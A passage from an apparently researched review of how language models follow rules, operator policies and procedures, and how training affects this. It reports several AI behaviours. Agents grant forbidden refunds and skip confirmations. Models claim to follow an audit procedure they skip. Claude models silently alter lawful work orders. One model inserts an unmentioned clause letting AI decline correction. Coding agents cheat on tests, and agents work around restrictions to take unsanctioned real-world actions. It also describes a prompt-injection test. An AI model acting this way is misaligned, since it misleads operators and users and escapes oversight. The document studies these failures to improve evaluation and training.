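The success is limited. Almost two-thirds of conversations still failed after stage 3, and when unfamiliar types of rule were included, the list was exactly right only half the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method cut relapse from 23.0% to 14.4%, but in a second run on Llama, the fall from 12.4% to 9.7% was within the margin of error. The training also made the Llama model worse at ordinary constraints, lowering its IFEval score from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained and untrained models' parameters recovered most of that loss, but relapse returned to about its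 original level.

When a list supplied from outside also named the withdrawn rules, under a heading telling the model not to follow them, relapse rose to 38%. Rana similarly found that banned words could become more likely once the prompt had named them. Zhu instead merged the rules still in force into a single new prompt and observed no relapse in 2,968 trials, but 7–11% of the replies contained code that the checker could not read.

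### What improves with better models

Relapse may be mainly a weakness of small models. In Zhu's experiment, the larger Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code never relapsed in about 600 trials each, which puts their true rate below roughly 0.5% on that task. Sensitivity to wording has also fallen with each generation, as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 shows. Together with the IFScale rerun, these results suggest that better models follow rules much more reliably when the wording, the number of rules or the conversation changes.

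Satisfying several demanding rules at once has improved less. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and graded only the final reply. It included only tasks that a leading model had solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still passed only 48.4% of them. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, though the chance of meeting any given constraint hardly changed. Stronger models passed more often with one constraint, but with three, nearly all of them passed only about a third as often. The two Gemini models passed about half as often.

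A writer can add a keyword to a report without changing the rest of it. Many IFBench constraints, such as a fixed position for a word or a range for the total length, restrict the whole text, so a change that satisfies one can break another. This may be why models can follow 500 keyword rules and still fail on three constraints that restrict the whole text.

Xu and colleagues found no decline in compliance between four and ten turns, and models followed rules from the first turn as often as those from the last. But in the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), accuracy with a single rule fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 63% when users added rules one at a time. Accuracy recovered whenever a new rule replaced the old one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost up to 40% and ended below 60% accuracy when rules accumulated.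 Canaverde and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models and none of the leading commercial ones, whose accuracy may fall less.

The gap between the two tests could also be partly due to who wrote the earlier replies. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same earlier replies, written by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In the longer conversations, each model was given its own earlier replies, including any that broke a rule, and models tend to continue a pattern already in the conversation.

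Whether a model tells the user about a conflict seems to depend more on training choices than on ability. When there were one or two conflicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged them in 32% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 45%, although the two models were almost equally good at detecting a conflict when asked.

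## Compliance with operators' policies and prescribed procedures

Companies write a specification, the full set of rules for one deployment. Many of these rules limit what an agent may do as well as what it may write. Such rules can conflict with what the customer wants, and an agent can break them without the final answer showing it.

### Specifications for five deployments

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecBench, which tests models on five specifications, one each for children's stories, travel planning, health education, software development and biochemical procedures. The specifications contain 103 rules in total, with about ten safety rules and about ten behavioural rules each. The behavioural rules cover content, goals and format. Each specification has 300 prompts, of which 100 are safe and 200 could lead the model to break a safety rule.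 Because models easily detect openly harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues disguised the unsafe prompts with tactics taken from logs of real users.

GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each rule, breaks it, or falls outside it. Let R be 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and let b be the share of applicable behavioural rules that it meets. The answer's score is

s = (1 − R) × (0.3 + 0.7b)

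Suppose eight behavioural rules apply to a request for a bedtime story. A story that meets six of them and breaks no safety rule scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.825. If the same story also broke a safety rule, it would score 0. A refusal that meets none of the behavioural rules scores 0.3, so a model that refused every request would get about 30%.

Most of the 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 65%. GPT-5-chat scored highest at 82.14%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 69.20%. Zhang and colleagues credit GPT-5-chat's lead to OpenAI's "safe completion" training, which rewards helpfulness only when the answer is safe. Reasoning about the rules before answering also helped. One method that does this, ALIGN3, raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.0% to 62.9%.

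A combined score of 65% can describe a model that meets every behavioural rule but breaks a safety rule in 35% of its answers, or one that never breaks a safety rule but meets half of the behavioural rules. A publisher of children's stories could perhaps use the second model but certainly not the first. The benchmark also reports separate scores for safety and behaviour, which are more useful to an operator than the combined score.

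GPT-4.1 helped write SpecBench, judged the answers and came second, so the judging could be biased. But other judging models gave highly correlated scores, and the developers checked the verdicts against human ones. More importantly, SpecBench differs from real deployments because it puts the rules in the user's question. An operator would normally put them in a system prompt, where GPT-5 did worse on AdvancedIF.

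### Agents that apply a company's policy

τ²-bench keeps the written policy and simulated customer of τ-bench, but in its telecoms tasks the customer also has to act, for example by changing settings on a phone that the agent cannot reach. AutomationBench-AA is the component of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that credits an objective only if the agent violates no guardrail, which makes it stricter than τ-bench's comparison of final databases.

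Such a score still combines two kinds of failure. An agent that scores 60% may have left the other 40% of its objectives unfinished or broken rules to finish them. The airline can pass an unfinished request to an employee, but it may not find out about a forbidden refund until after the money has been paid.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) simulates an airline, Skyway Air. AI models build customer-service agents, which handle customers' tickets using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One ticket contained a fake system message ordering a $500 travel credit. No agent paid it, even in 27 runs where the builder had left out the airline's rule against such messages. But when customers who were not entitled to a payment politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents paid. One customer wrote, "Please skip the usual steps and just issue it." Agents paid even when the relevant rule was in their instructions.

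The difference makes sense if compliance depends on what developers trained for. Fake system messages are a threat in every deployment, so a developer can train a model to resist them. But a 72-hour cancellation rule exists only in the airline's policy, and refusing a polite customer goes against the model's habit of helping. In this test, only guardrails engineered by the builder stopped the payouts.

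Most of the agents also failed when a customer needed to correct a mistake. They issued the payment or closed the chat as soon as a booking was named, before the customer could confirm it. The airline's confirmation rule is meant to prevent this error.

Failures to consult the user are common elsewhere too. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents in five harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and standing instructions. Some of its tasks require information that only the user has, but 29.5% of attempts at these tasks ended without any reply from the user. The benchmark also adds instructions to tasks that a reference model could already solve, so violations are less likely to result from the difficulty of the task itself. Averaged across models, agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of responses, about when to ask for clarification, and about procedure,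 such as avoiding redundant tool calls. Models differed widely, however, and GPT-6 Astra broke instructions about clarification only 1.1% of the time.

The way an operator words a rule can also make models less likely to follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) deployed 12 models as purchasing assistants bound by environmental regulations. The models often broke the regulations when compliance cost money or they faced social pressure. Stating the penalty for a violation could lead to more violations, because the models then treated a legal duty as a cost to weigh against the savings. Neither the choice of model nor its benchmark scores adequately predicted compliance.

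### Procedures that the answer does not show

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested process constraints with a task taken from auditing. A model has to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but it also has a tool that processes them all in one batch. The surrounding software logs which tool the model uses. The table gives Shin's main measure, the share of files that the model opened individually, under four wordings of the request, with ten sessions for each model and wording.

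| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 62% | 48% |

Under the first wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool instead each time. Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which a model claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which it actually follows it. The gap here is 100 percentage points.

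If "check these files" was the whole request, the column of zeros shows no violation, because a batch call broke no explicit constraint. But if those words accompanied a standing instruction to open each file individually, all six models ignored it. Shin's description of the wordings does not settle which was the case, though a model could have agreed to the procedure only if someone had mentioned it. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. A single correction during the session also restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

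Mentioning a deadline raised compliance from 0% to 100% in three models. This is puzzling because time pressure should make the batch tool more attractive. The models may have been responding more to small changes in wording than to the effort involved.

Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure. On average, the models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document. The masking task offered no batch tool, so the models broke the rule by skipping steps. Average compliance was 63% for reporting findings after each file and 20% for comparing three separately read sources. Claude Sonnet 4 always complied with these last two procedures, while Llama never did.

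Shin argues that preference training produces this pattern because recorded reasons appear in the answer and make it look thorough, while masking leaves little for a rater to admire. This fits the earlier point that a reward model cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its input. But Shin did not measure any model's reward or compare models before and after preference training. The same pattern would appear if the models had learned to explain their decisions from ordinary text that seldom showed anyone masking data first.

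Removing the batch tool raised average compliance across three models from 0% to about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. Without the batch tool, a model can read the files only one at a time, so the two perfect scores are evidence that a software barrier works, not that the models became more willing to comply. Llama apparently left most of the files unopened. Removing a tool can prevent a forbidden action, but it can't make a model do the required work. To enforce that work, the software would have to withhold something, for example by refusing to accept a final report until the log contains 50 separate reads.

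Training on examples of correct behaviour helped less. In a small pilot, Shin fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sessions that followed the procedure. The models then chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure.

### Whether a reward that ignores procedure causes violations

Shin offers a theorem that a compliance gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on text. Write t for what the model tells the user and a for what it does, as recorded in the log. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

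1. The user's benefit depends on a.
2. The reward depends only on t.
3. For every policy that earns the maximum reward, a still varies when t is held fixed.

The first three steps of the proof lead to the conclusion that some other policy earns the same reward and serves the user better. This is plausible, since a model that falsely writes "I read each file individually" could write the same sentence after actually doing so. But since both policies earn the same reward, the proof still has to show why the model would choose the batch tool.

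The final step of the proof adds the premise that the model takes whichever route has the lowest "latent cost", but none of the three assumptions involves cost. The third assumption also excludes a model that always follows the procedure, although such a model could write the same text and earn the same reward. A model that sometimes breaks the procedure need not have a positive gap. If it never mentions the procedure and follows it in half of its sessions, its gap is minus 50 points.

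The earlier odds formula shows how much the effect of training depends on the reward a model loses by complying. Training multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the net reward advantage of complying. The formula still holds if y includes the model's tool calls. When the reward ignores procedure and complying does not lower the reward for the task, Δ is 0 and the odds do not change. A model that skipped the procedure 20% of the time before training will skip it 20% of the time afterwards.

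Now suppose that complying lowers the reward by 0.2, perhaps because 50 separate calls use up the model's token budget before it can finish. With β = 0.1, Δ/β is −2, so the odds of a violation rise from 0.25 to 1.85 and the violation rate rises from 20% to 65%. Violations would instead become rarer if careful reading raised the reward, which could happen if it helped the model find errors that the grader counts. A reward that ignores procedure therefore fails to correct violations, but it increases them only if complying lowers the reward.

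In practice it often will, since extra steps take time and give an agent more chances to make mistakes. The second assumption fits RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it, but not agent training with verifiers that check a task's result. These verifiers usually don't check procedure either, so a similar argument applies. Shin accepts that the theorem does not cover rewards based on the tool-call log.

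### What the text reveals about the procedure

A second theorem by Shin concerns detection. It uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let f(t) be any verdict that a person or a model reaches from the text alone. Then

I(a; f(t)) ≤ I(a; t)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a reader cannot learn more about the model's actions from the text than the text contains, but it does not limit how much the text contains.

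Suppose a model follows the procedure in half of its sessions. Its report quotes a detail from every file in 90% of the sessions where it complies and 20% of those where it doesn't. An auditor who judges a session compliant only when the report contains such details will be right 85% of the time. The report provides about 0.4 of the 1 bit needed to determine whether the model complied, so the auditor's success is consistent with the inequality.

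Shin reaches the stronger conclusion by looking only at the residual, a − E[a | t], which is the difference between what the model did and the best prediction from the text. Almost by definition, a reader of the text cannot predict this residual, but the proof still has to assume that it is statistically independent of the text. Let a be 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not, and let p(t) be the probability of compliance given text t. The residual is then 1 − p(t) or −p(t). Its distribution is the same for every text only if p(t) never changes, so that the text carries no information, or if the text always determines whether the model complied. The assumption therefore rules out every case where the text is only partly informative, including the auditor's.

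The proof ends with a lower bound on a reader's error rate, but the bound is positive only if the residual has more than one bit of uncertainty. Yes/no outcomes have at most one bit, so the bound gives no minimum error for them.

Shin's experiment with human readers does not settle the question either. Nine raters classified 29 items by reading only the models' text, and the majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Raters who distrusted every session would have produced the same result even if the text was informative. Six language models classified the same items correctly 40–53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. Guessing among the three categories would give about 33%, so the text probably held some information, but 29 items are too few to say how much.

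An operator who needs to know whether the agent followed a procedure should still check the log, because a session that followed the procedure and one that didn't can produce exactly the same text. For the airline, a program can check whether a customer's message came between the agent's proposal and its change to the booking, without relying on the agent's own account.

Shin is the study's sole author, and most of the experiments used five to ten runs per condition. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the zeros in particular may not describe current models. However, *MultiVerse* found that procedural instructions are still among those newer agents break most often.

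### Silent changes to lawful orders

A model can also complete a task but alter what the user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 areas of business. The orders included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy and updating an internal programming interface. A model could suggest changes if it kept them clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when the model weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change.

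Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon (13.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol (12.4%) had the highest rates among them, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. The two Claude models are among the strongest available, so general ability did not prevent this failure.

Some runs produced no usable result. The rates above count these runs as containing no override, so they cannot explain why Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have far higher rates than the other models. Excluding them raises the rates to 46.3% and 35.8%, respectively, which implies about 134 and 120 usable runs out of 145.

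The judging matters more, because any draft fills in details that the order left open, and the judge has to decide whether those details change the order. If the judge caught every real override but also wrongly flagged 5% of faithful drafts from every model, the true override rate would be about 33% for the two Claude models together and just under 1% for the others, so the contrast would remain. A judge that mistook Claude's usual caveats for changes to the order would be a bigger problem, because that error would affect only Claude. Comparing the verdicts with those of human experts, separately for each company's models, would show whether this happened.

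AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the subject. MIT Technology Review lists AlShikh as co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which has its own family of models, Palmyra. Writer sells businesses a platform for building and supervising AI agents, so it competes with Anthropic for the customers who would care most about this result. This interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

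### Possible causes

Preference training could contribute to silent changes if raters preferred softened drafts and did not check them line by line against the order. But the other models' developers probably use preference training too, and most of those models rarely made silent changes. So preference training in general cannot explain why Claude's rate was so much higher.

Training in values is a more likely cause. Anthropic trains Claude on a written statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. Training a model to care about employees, patients and the weaker party to a contract could lead it to soften orders that might hurt them. The gap between the Claude models and the others was widest in areas where orders affect such people. The Claude models overrode 66.7% of orders in human resources and 65.4% in healthcare operations, compared with 5.1% and 5.9% for the other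 models. Both groups had their highest rates in legal work, 70.8% and 19.9%, so some of the changes there may come from drafting conventions that all the models have learned. Each area had only about 12 orders, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Concern for other people would explain the changes but not the failure to disclose them. In a very different experiment, Opus 5.5 was almost completely open. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks with a conflict over the tests. Agents could cheat by writing a special case into their code or by changing the test file. Across all versions, they cheated in 64.4% of episodes. Opus 5.5 never cheated in 60 episodes and disclosed the conflict in 96.7% of them. Claude Sonnet 5, released three months earlier, cheated in 80% of its episodes.

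Opus 5.5 therefore does not always hide conflicts. It may treat a faulty test as a problem to report but treat softening a clause as ordinary good drafting. Or Anthropic may have trained it to be open about tests, and that training did not carry over to business documents. To find out, researchers could give the same work orders to versions of the model from before and after each stage of training.

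Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of cases, Claude said it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. But a model that tends to agree with users may accept an accusation regardless of what caused the change.

In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) recounts asking Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make it seem natural for an AI to accept correction, even in extreme cases. The model added a clause, without mentioning it, that allowed an AI to decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. This undermined the experiment that the documents were for. When Lundqvist pressed it for an explanation, the model replied that it had no reason in its notes and had most likely copied the idea. The clause fits the theory that the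 model acted on its own values, but the explanation does not, and neither the theory nor the explanation can be checked from the conversation.

Anthropic, Claude's developer, treats cases where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions as a separate risk from harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request. Examples include protecting another model and steering a human co-worker. Training against harmful compliance could make these cases more common if the model learns to avoid harm without also learning to be open about doing so.

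### Flagging a concern

Some of the models' concerns may well have been justified. A lawful payment term can still ruin a small supplier, and a manager may welcome a warning. If the model writes the term as ordered and adds a separate note, the manager can make an informed decision. If it refuses openly, the manager at least knows the work is not done. If the model changes the term without saying so, the company may sign a contract that differs from what it negotiated and discover this only in a dispute.

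*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for agents that could apply here. A request usually takes certain things for granted, for example that the customer has only one reservation to cancel. An agent may act if each of these assumptions reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

- Settled: what the agent has observed shows that the assumption is true.
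- Resolved: the agent raised the question and the user decided it or explicitly authorised the action.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the assumption while the action could still be undone.

If an agent drafting a contract assumes that the user would accept a softer term and makes the change without saying so, that assumption is in none of the three states. A note beside the draft would disclose it in time. An operator's explicit constraint can be stricter than this general standard of good conduct. The airline requires confirmation before a cancellation, so an agent that cancels a booking and then mentions a second one has broken the rule, even though it disclosed the problem while the cancellation could still be undone.

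Models can also flag too much. In *ConInstruct*, models told to look for conflicts asked many unnecessary questions, and users who receive a warning with every draft will stop reading the warnings. An operator can reduce unnecessary flags by specifying what deserves a note and where the notes should go, but that rule would itself be a context-dependent constraint, which the model might not follow.

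### Working around a restriction

Similar failures have had effects outside tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

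Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a second report released two weeks later, examined a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally applies to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 10% to 36%.

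Anthropic uses "unsanctioned" for actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, which includes more than breaking explicit constraints. A model that leaves a simulated network may be ignoring a stated limit or may have misjudged an unstated one. An operator can reduce the risk of misjudgment by writing the limit down. To prevent violations of a written limit, the operator needs either a model that obeys it or a barrier the model cannot get around.

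An agent that is rewarded only for finishing a task has little reason to stop when it is blocked, because stopping scores no better than failing. If its training also included many tasks where success required getting past an error message, it may treat an operator's restriction as another error. Neither report establishes that this happened, but the possibility is a reason for the airline to test both whether the booking system rejects a change and what the agent does after a rejection.

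## Training on checked compliance, and its cost to the rest of the answer

Unlike preference training, RLVR puts a verifier's result directly into the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did this for constraints that code can check, in five steps:

1. Take an ordinary request and append one or more constraints, leaving out combinations that contradict each other. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.
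2. Have the model write 16 answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
3. Run every constraint's verifier on every answer.
4. Add up the results to get a reward for each answer.
5. Update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to the same prompt with each other.

The reward in step 4 is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

where vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ let the developer make some constraints count for more. For a group of G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G, GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

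Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose a prompt has three constraints worth one point each, and the model writes four answers that meet three, two, two and one of them. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. In a weaker group, an answer that met two constraints would have a positive advantage. Comparing answers within a group thus adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt without a second network to estimate it.

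If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. Partial credit makes this less common, because answers can earn different rewards even when none meets every constraint. But if the constraints are weighted equally, breaking the airline's ticket rule lowers the reward as much as running over 80 words. The developer has to set the weights to reflect which violation matters more.

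The method can only reinforce answers that the model already writes sometimes. Peng and colleagues checked for such answers before training two models on constraints. On IFEval, the chance that at least one of 64 answers passed was more than 20 percentage points higher than the chance that a single answer did, so training had plenty of compliant answers to reinforce.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

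Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train a Tülu 3 8B model that had already gone through DPO. They trained it on the 25 constraint templates from IFEval and 29 new ones, but on none of the 58 in IFBench. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, where accuracy on word constraints rose from 7% to 48%. RLVR cut the odds of failure by a factor of 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench, whereas the earlier DPO stage, which used general preferences, had cut them by factors of only 1.6 and 1.3.

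Preference training can also use verifiers, by labelling a compliant answer as the better one in each pair. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts. DPO trained the model on pairs in which one answer met every constraint and the other broke at least one, while GRPO used the verifiers' results on the model's own answers.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
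| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 |

For the model that had already gone through DPO, GRPO led by ten points on IFEval and 1.3 points on IFBench. The IFBench lead is four prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance. Most of GRPO's advantage was therefore on constraints the model had been trained on.

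In this comparison GRPO scored only 30.6 on IFBench, against 44.6 in the main run. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. To build the DPO pairs, Pyatkin and colleagues needed a compliant answer from one of five existing models, which left mostly easy prompts. Of the cases these models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. A verifier can score answers to any prompt, including ones that no available model can answer correctly. RLVR's main advantage over DPO may therefore be that it can train on harder prompts.

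More varied training helped in several ways. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although no prompt in IFEval or IFBench has more than three. On IFEval, training with a wider range of numbers in the constraints worked at least as well as training with the test's own range. Adding more of IFEval's templates improved IFEval scores but made little difference to IFBench scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mixing in conversations where the user asks the model to rewrite an earlier answer under a constraint raised the IFBench score from 45.9 to 54.8, even though IFBench's standard prompts have a single turn.

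Starting from a base model also helped with unfamiliar constraints. After RLVR, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for Tülu 3, which is built on the same base. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7, compared with 45.9 for the instruct version. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, because the base models' prompt format encouraged them to reason before answering, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of skipping earlier post-training. The model trained from the Qwen base was also not a usable assistant. It won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3% of a set of school mathematics problems.

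### Soft constraints

VerIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, extends RLVR to soft constraints by combining code with a judging model. The code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges all the other constraints in a prompt together. Each check gives 1 if the answer meets all its constraints and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Peng and colleagues used the average of the two results as the reward. An answer of the right length in the wrong tone therefore gets 0.5, whereas multiplying the results would give it 0.

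They also needed prompts whose constraints did not conflict, so they took existing answers, had a model write down constraints that each answer already met, and added those constraints to the original request. This produced about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

The method raised the IFEval score of the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B from 68.4% to 84.5%. Its score on SysBench, which tests whether models follow system prompts, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, although the training data contained only single-turn requests. This gain is encouraging for an operator such as the airline, but the model still failed almost half of that test. A smaller judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts, produced comparable results at lower cost.

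*STAIF* tested the same VerIF model on IFBench, where it scored 23.5%, up from 22.1% before VerIF training. The model had therefore gained 16 points on IFEval but only 1.4 on IFBench, a pattern similar to the one in the comparison between GRPO and DPO.

*STAIF* proposes training on soft and hard constraints in separate stages. In the first stage, a model writes one answer to the full prompt and three worse ones. To get the worse answers, it writes to altered prompts that omit half of the soft constraints, omit all of them, or reverse their meaning. Training then raises the probability of the good answer y⁺ over the three others with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

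P(y⁺ preferred) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ⁻)))

With only one worse answer, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. If the good answer scores 3 points higher than each worse answer, its chance of being chosen is 95% against one and 87% against three, so the model still has more to learn from the larger set. Training with three worse answers gave better results than training with one.

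The second stage uses GRPO, and the reward is the share of hard constraints that an answer meets. A language model writes the code that verifies these constraints. In a check of about 1,000 constraints, the code was correct for 96.3%. A typical prompt in the dataset has about four hard constraints, so if errors are independent, roughly one prompt in seven has faulty code for at least one constraint. Training then rewards the model for satisfying the faulty code instead of the constraint.

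The two stages together raised Tülu 3 8B from 68.3% to 90.4% on IFEval and from 22.1% to 50.3% on IFBench. To test whether separating the constraints matters, *STAIF* trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and then RLVR on all constraints together. That model scored 84.5% on IFEval and 41.1% on IFBench, while the separated version scored 87.0% and 44.2%. The difference on IFBench is about nine prompts from a single training run, so using both methods appears to matter more than separating the constraints.

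Compliance with broader sets of constraints improved much less. On CFBench, Tülu 3 8B met every constraint in 29% of prompts before training and 35% afterwards, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 33%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44% to 51%.

### Conflicts between the operator and the user

A model that follows every constraint it reads will also obey a customer who writes "ignore the airline's policy". Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for instructions from different sources. This order can be the same in every deployment even when the rules differ, so a developer can train a model to follow it without knowing what policy an airline will later write.

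According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, OpenAI first tried training a model to prioritize instructions in 2024, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, three levels of priority and language models as judges. The second attempt, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning with four levels (system, developer, user and tool) and replaced the judges with short Python programs. Training GPT-5-Mini on the new dataset improved its results by 10.0% on average across 16 benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), links failures of prioritization to disallowed content, leaks of private information and prompt injection, in which text from a website or tool contains instructions for the model.

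Guo and colleagues warn that such training can go wrong. A model may fail a test because it chose the wrong instruction, or because it chose the right one but could not carry it out. It may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing too much. An airline agent that refuses every request never lets a customer override the airline's instructions, so it would earn the maximum reward if only conflicts were scored. The training data therefore also need requests that the agent should carry out.

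An instruction hierarchy with more levels gives the model more relationships to learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Any two levels can conflict, which gives 10 pairs. For each pair, the model must follow the higher level when the two conflict and both when they are compatible.

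Conflicts also differ in content. A customer's request for 200 words conflicts with the airline's limit of 80, while a request for homework help conflicts with the whole purpose of a booking agent. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that existing training sets lack conflicts between two goals and that current models handle them poorly. It adds 9,544 preference pairs about such conflicts to 6,306 pairs about conflicts involving constraints.

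Models without effective training of this kind may favour either the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system and user instructions that conflicted on formatting, vocabulary or style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt, which fits the view that compliance improves with general ability.

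When the system prompt and the user conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations showed which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those activations in a suitable direction raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The experiment covered one model and four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts. The result suggests that a model can represent a conflict internally and still follow the wrong instruction.

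### Whether training can make a rule depend on context

A model trained to avoid something in one situation may avoid it everywhere. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, using prompts that never mentioned the ban. Agarwal trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on recipes with substitutes for the banned ingredients, and another by GRPO, with the share of the five ingredients absent from a recipe as the reward.

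When asked what it would use in 100 new dishes, the untrained model avoided all five banned ingredients 4% of the time, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned version and 92% for the GRPO version. But training also changed answers to a question that the ban should not have affected. When asked what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of the dish, the untrained model named at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned version and 14% for the GRPO version. The GRPO reward had not distinguished the model's own recipe from a description of someone else's.

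Agarwal then tried to teach the model this distinction with a new reward, which favoured leaving out banned ingredients when the prompt asked what the model would use and including them when it asked what a chef would use. The trained model named banned ingredients for 91% of the chef questions but avoided them in only about 3% of its own recipes. When one reward rose during training, the other tended to fall.

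Agarwal argues that one model could not satisfy both rewards because they pushed the same words in opposite directions. In principle, the model could have learned to respond differently to the two prompts, since they were not the same. The experiment was small, with 300 dishes, one pass through the data and updates to a small set of added parameters, and Agarwal accepts that the result holds only at this scale. More importantly for the airline, the model had to infer an unstated rule from rewards. A written rule in the prompt gives it much more information, and training on preference pairs with stated word limits had already taught a model to respond to the limit.

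Training on the ban also made it harder for an operator to discover the ban by asking the model. When Agarwal asked the models to list ingredients they would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five banned ingredients on average, the fine-tuned version 0.16 and the GRPO version 0.07. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not improve the fine-tuned version's score, and that version's compliance with the ban fell from 90% to 78%.

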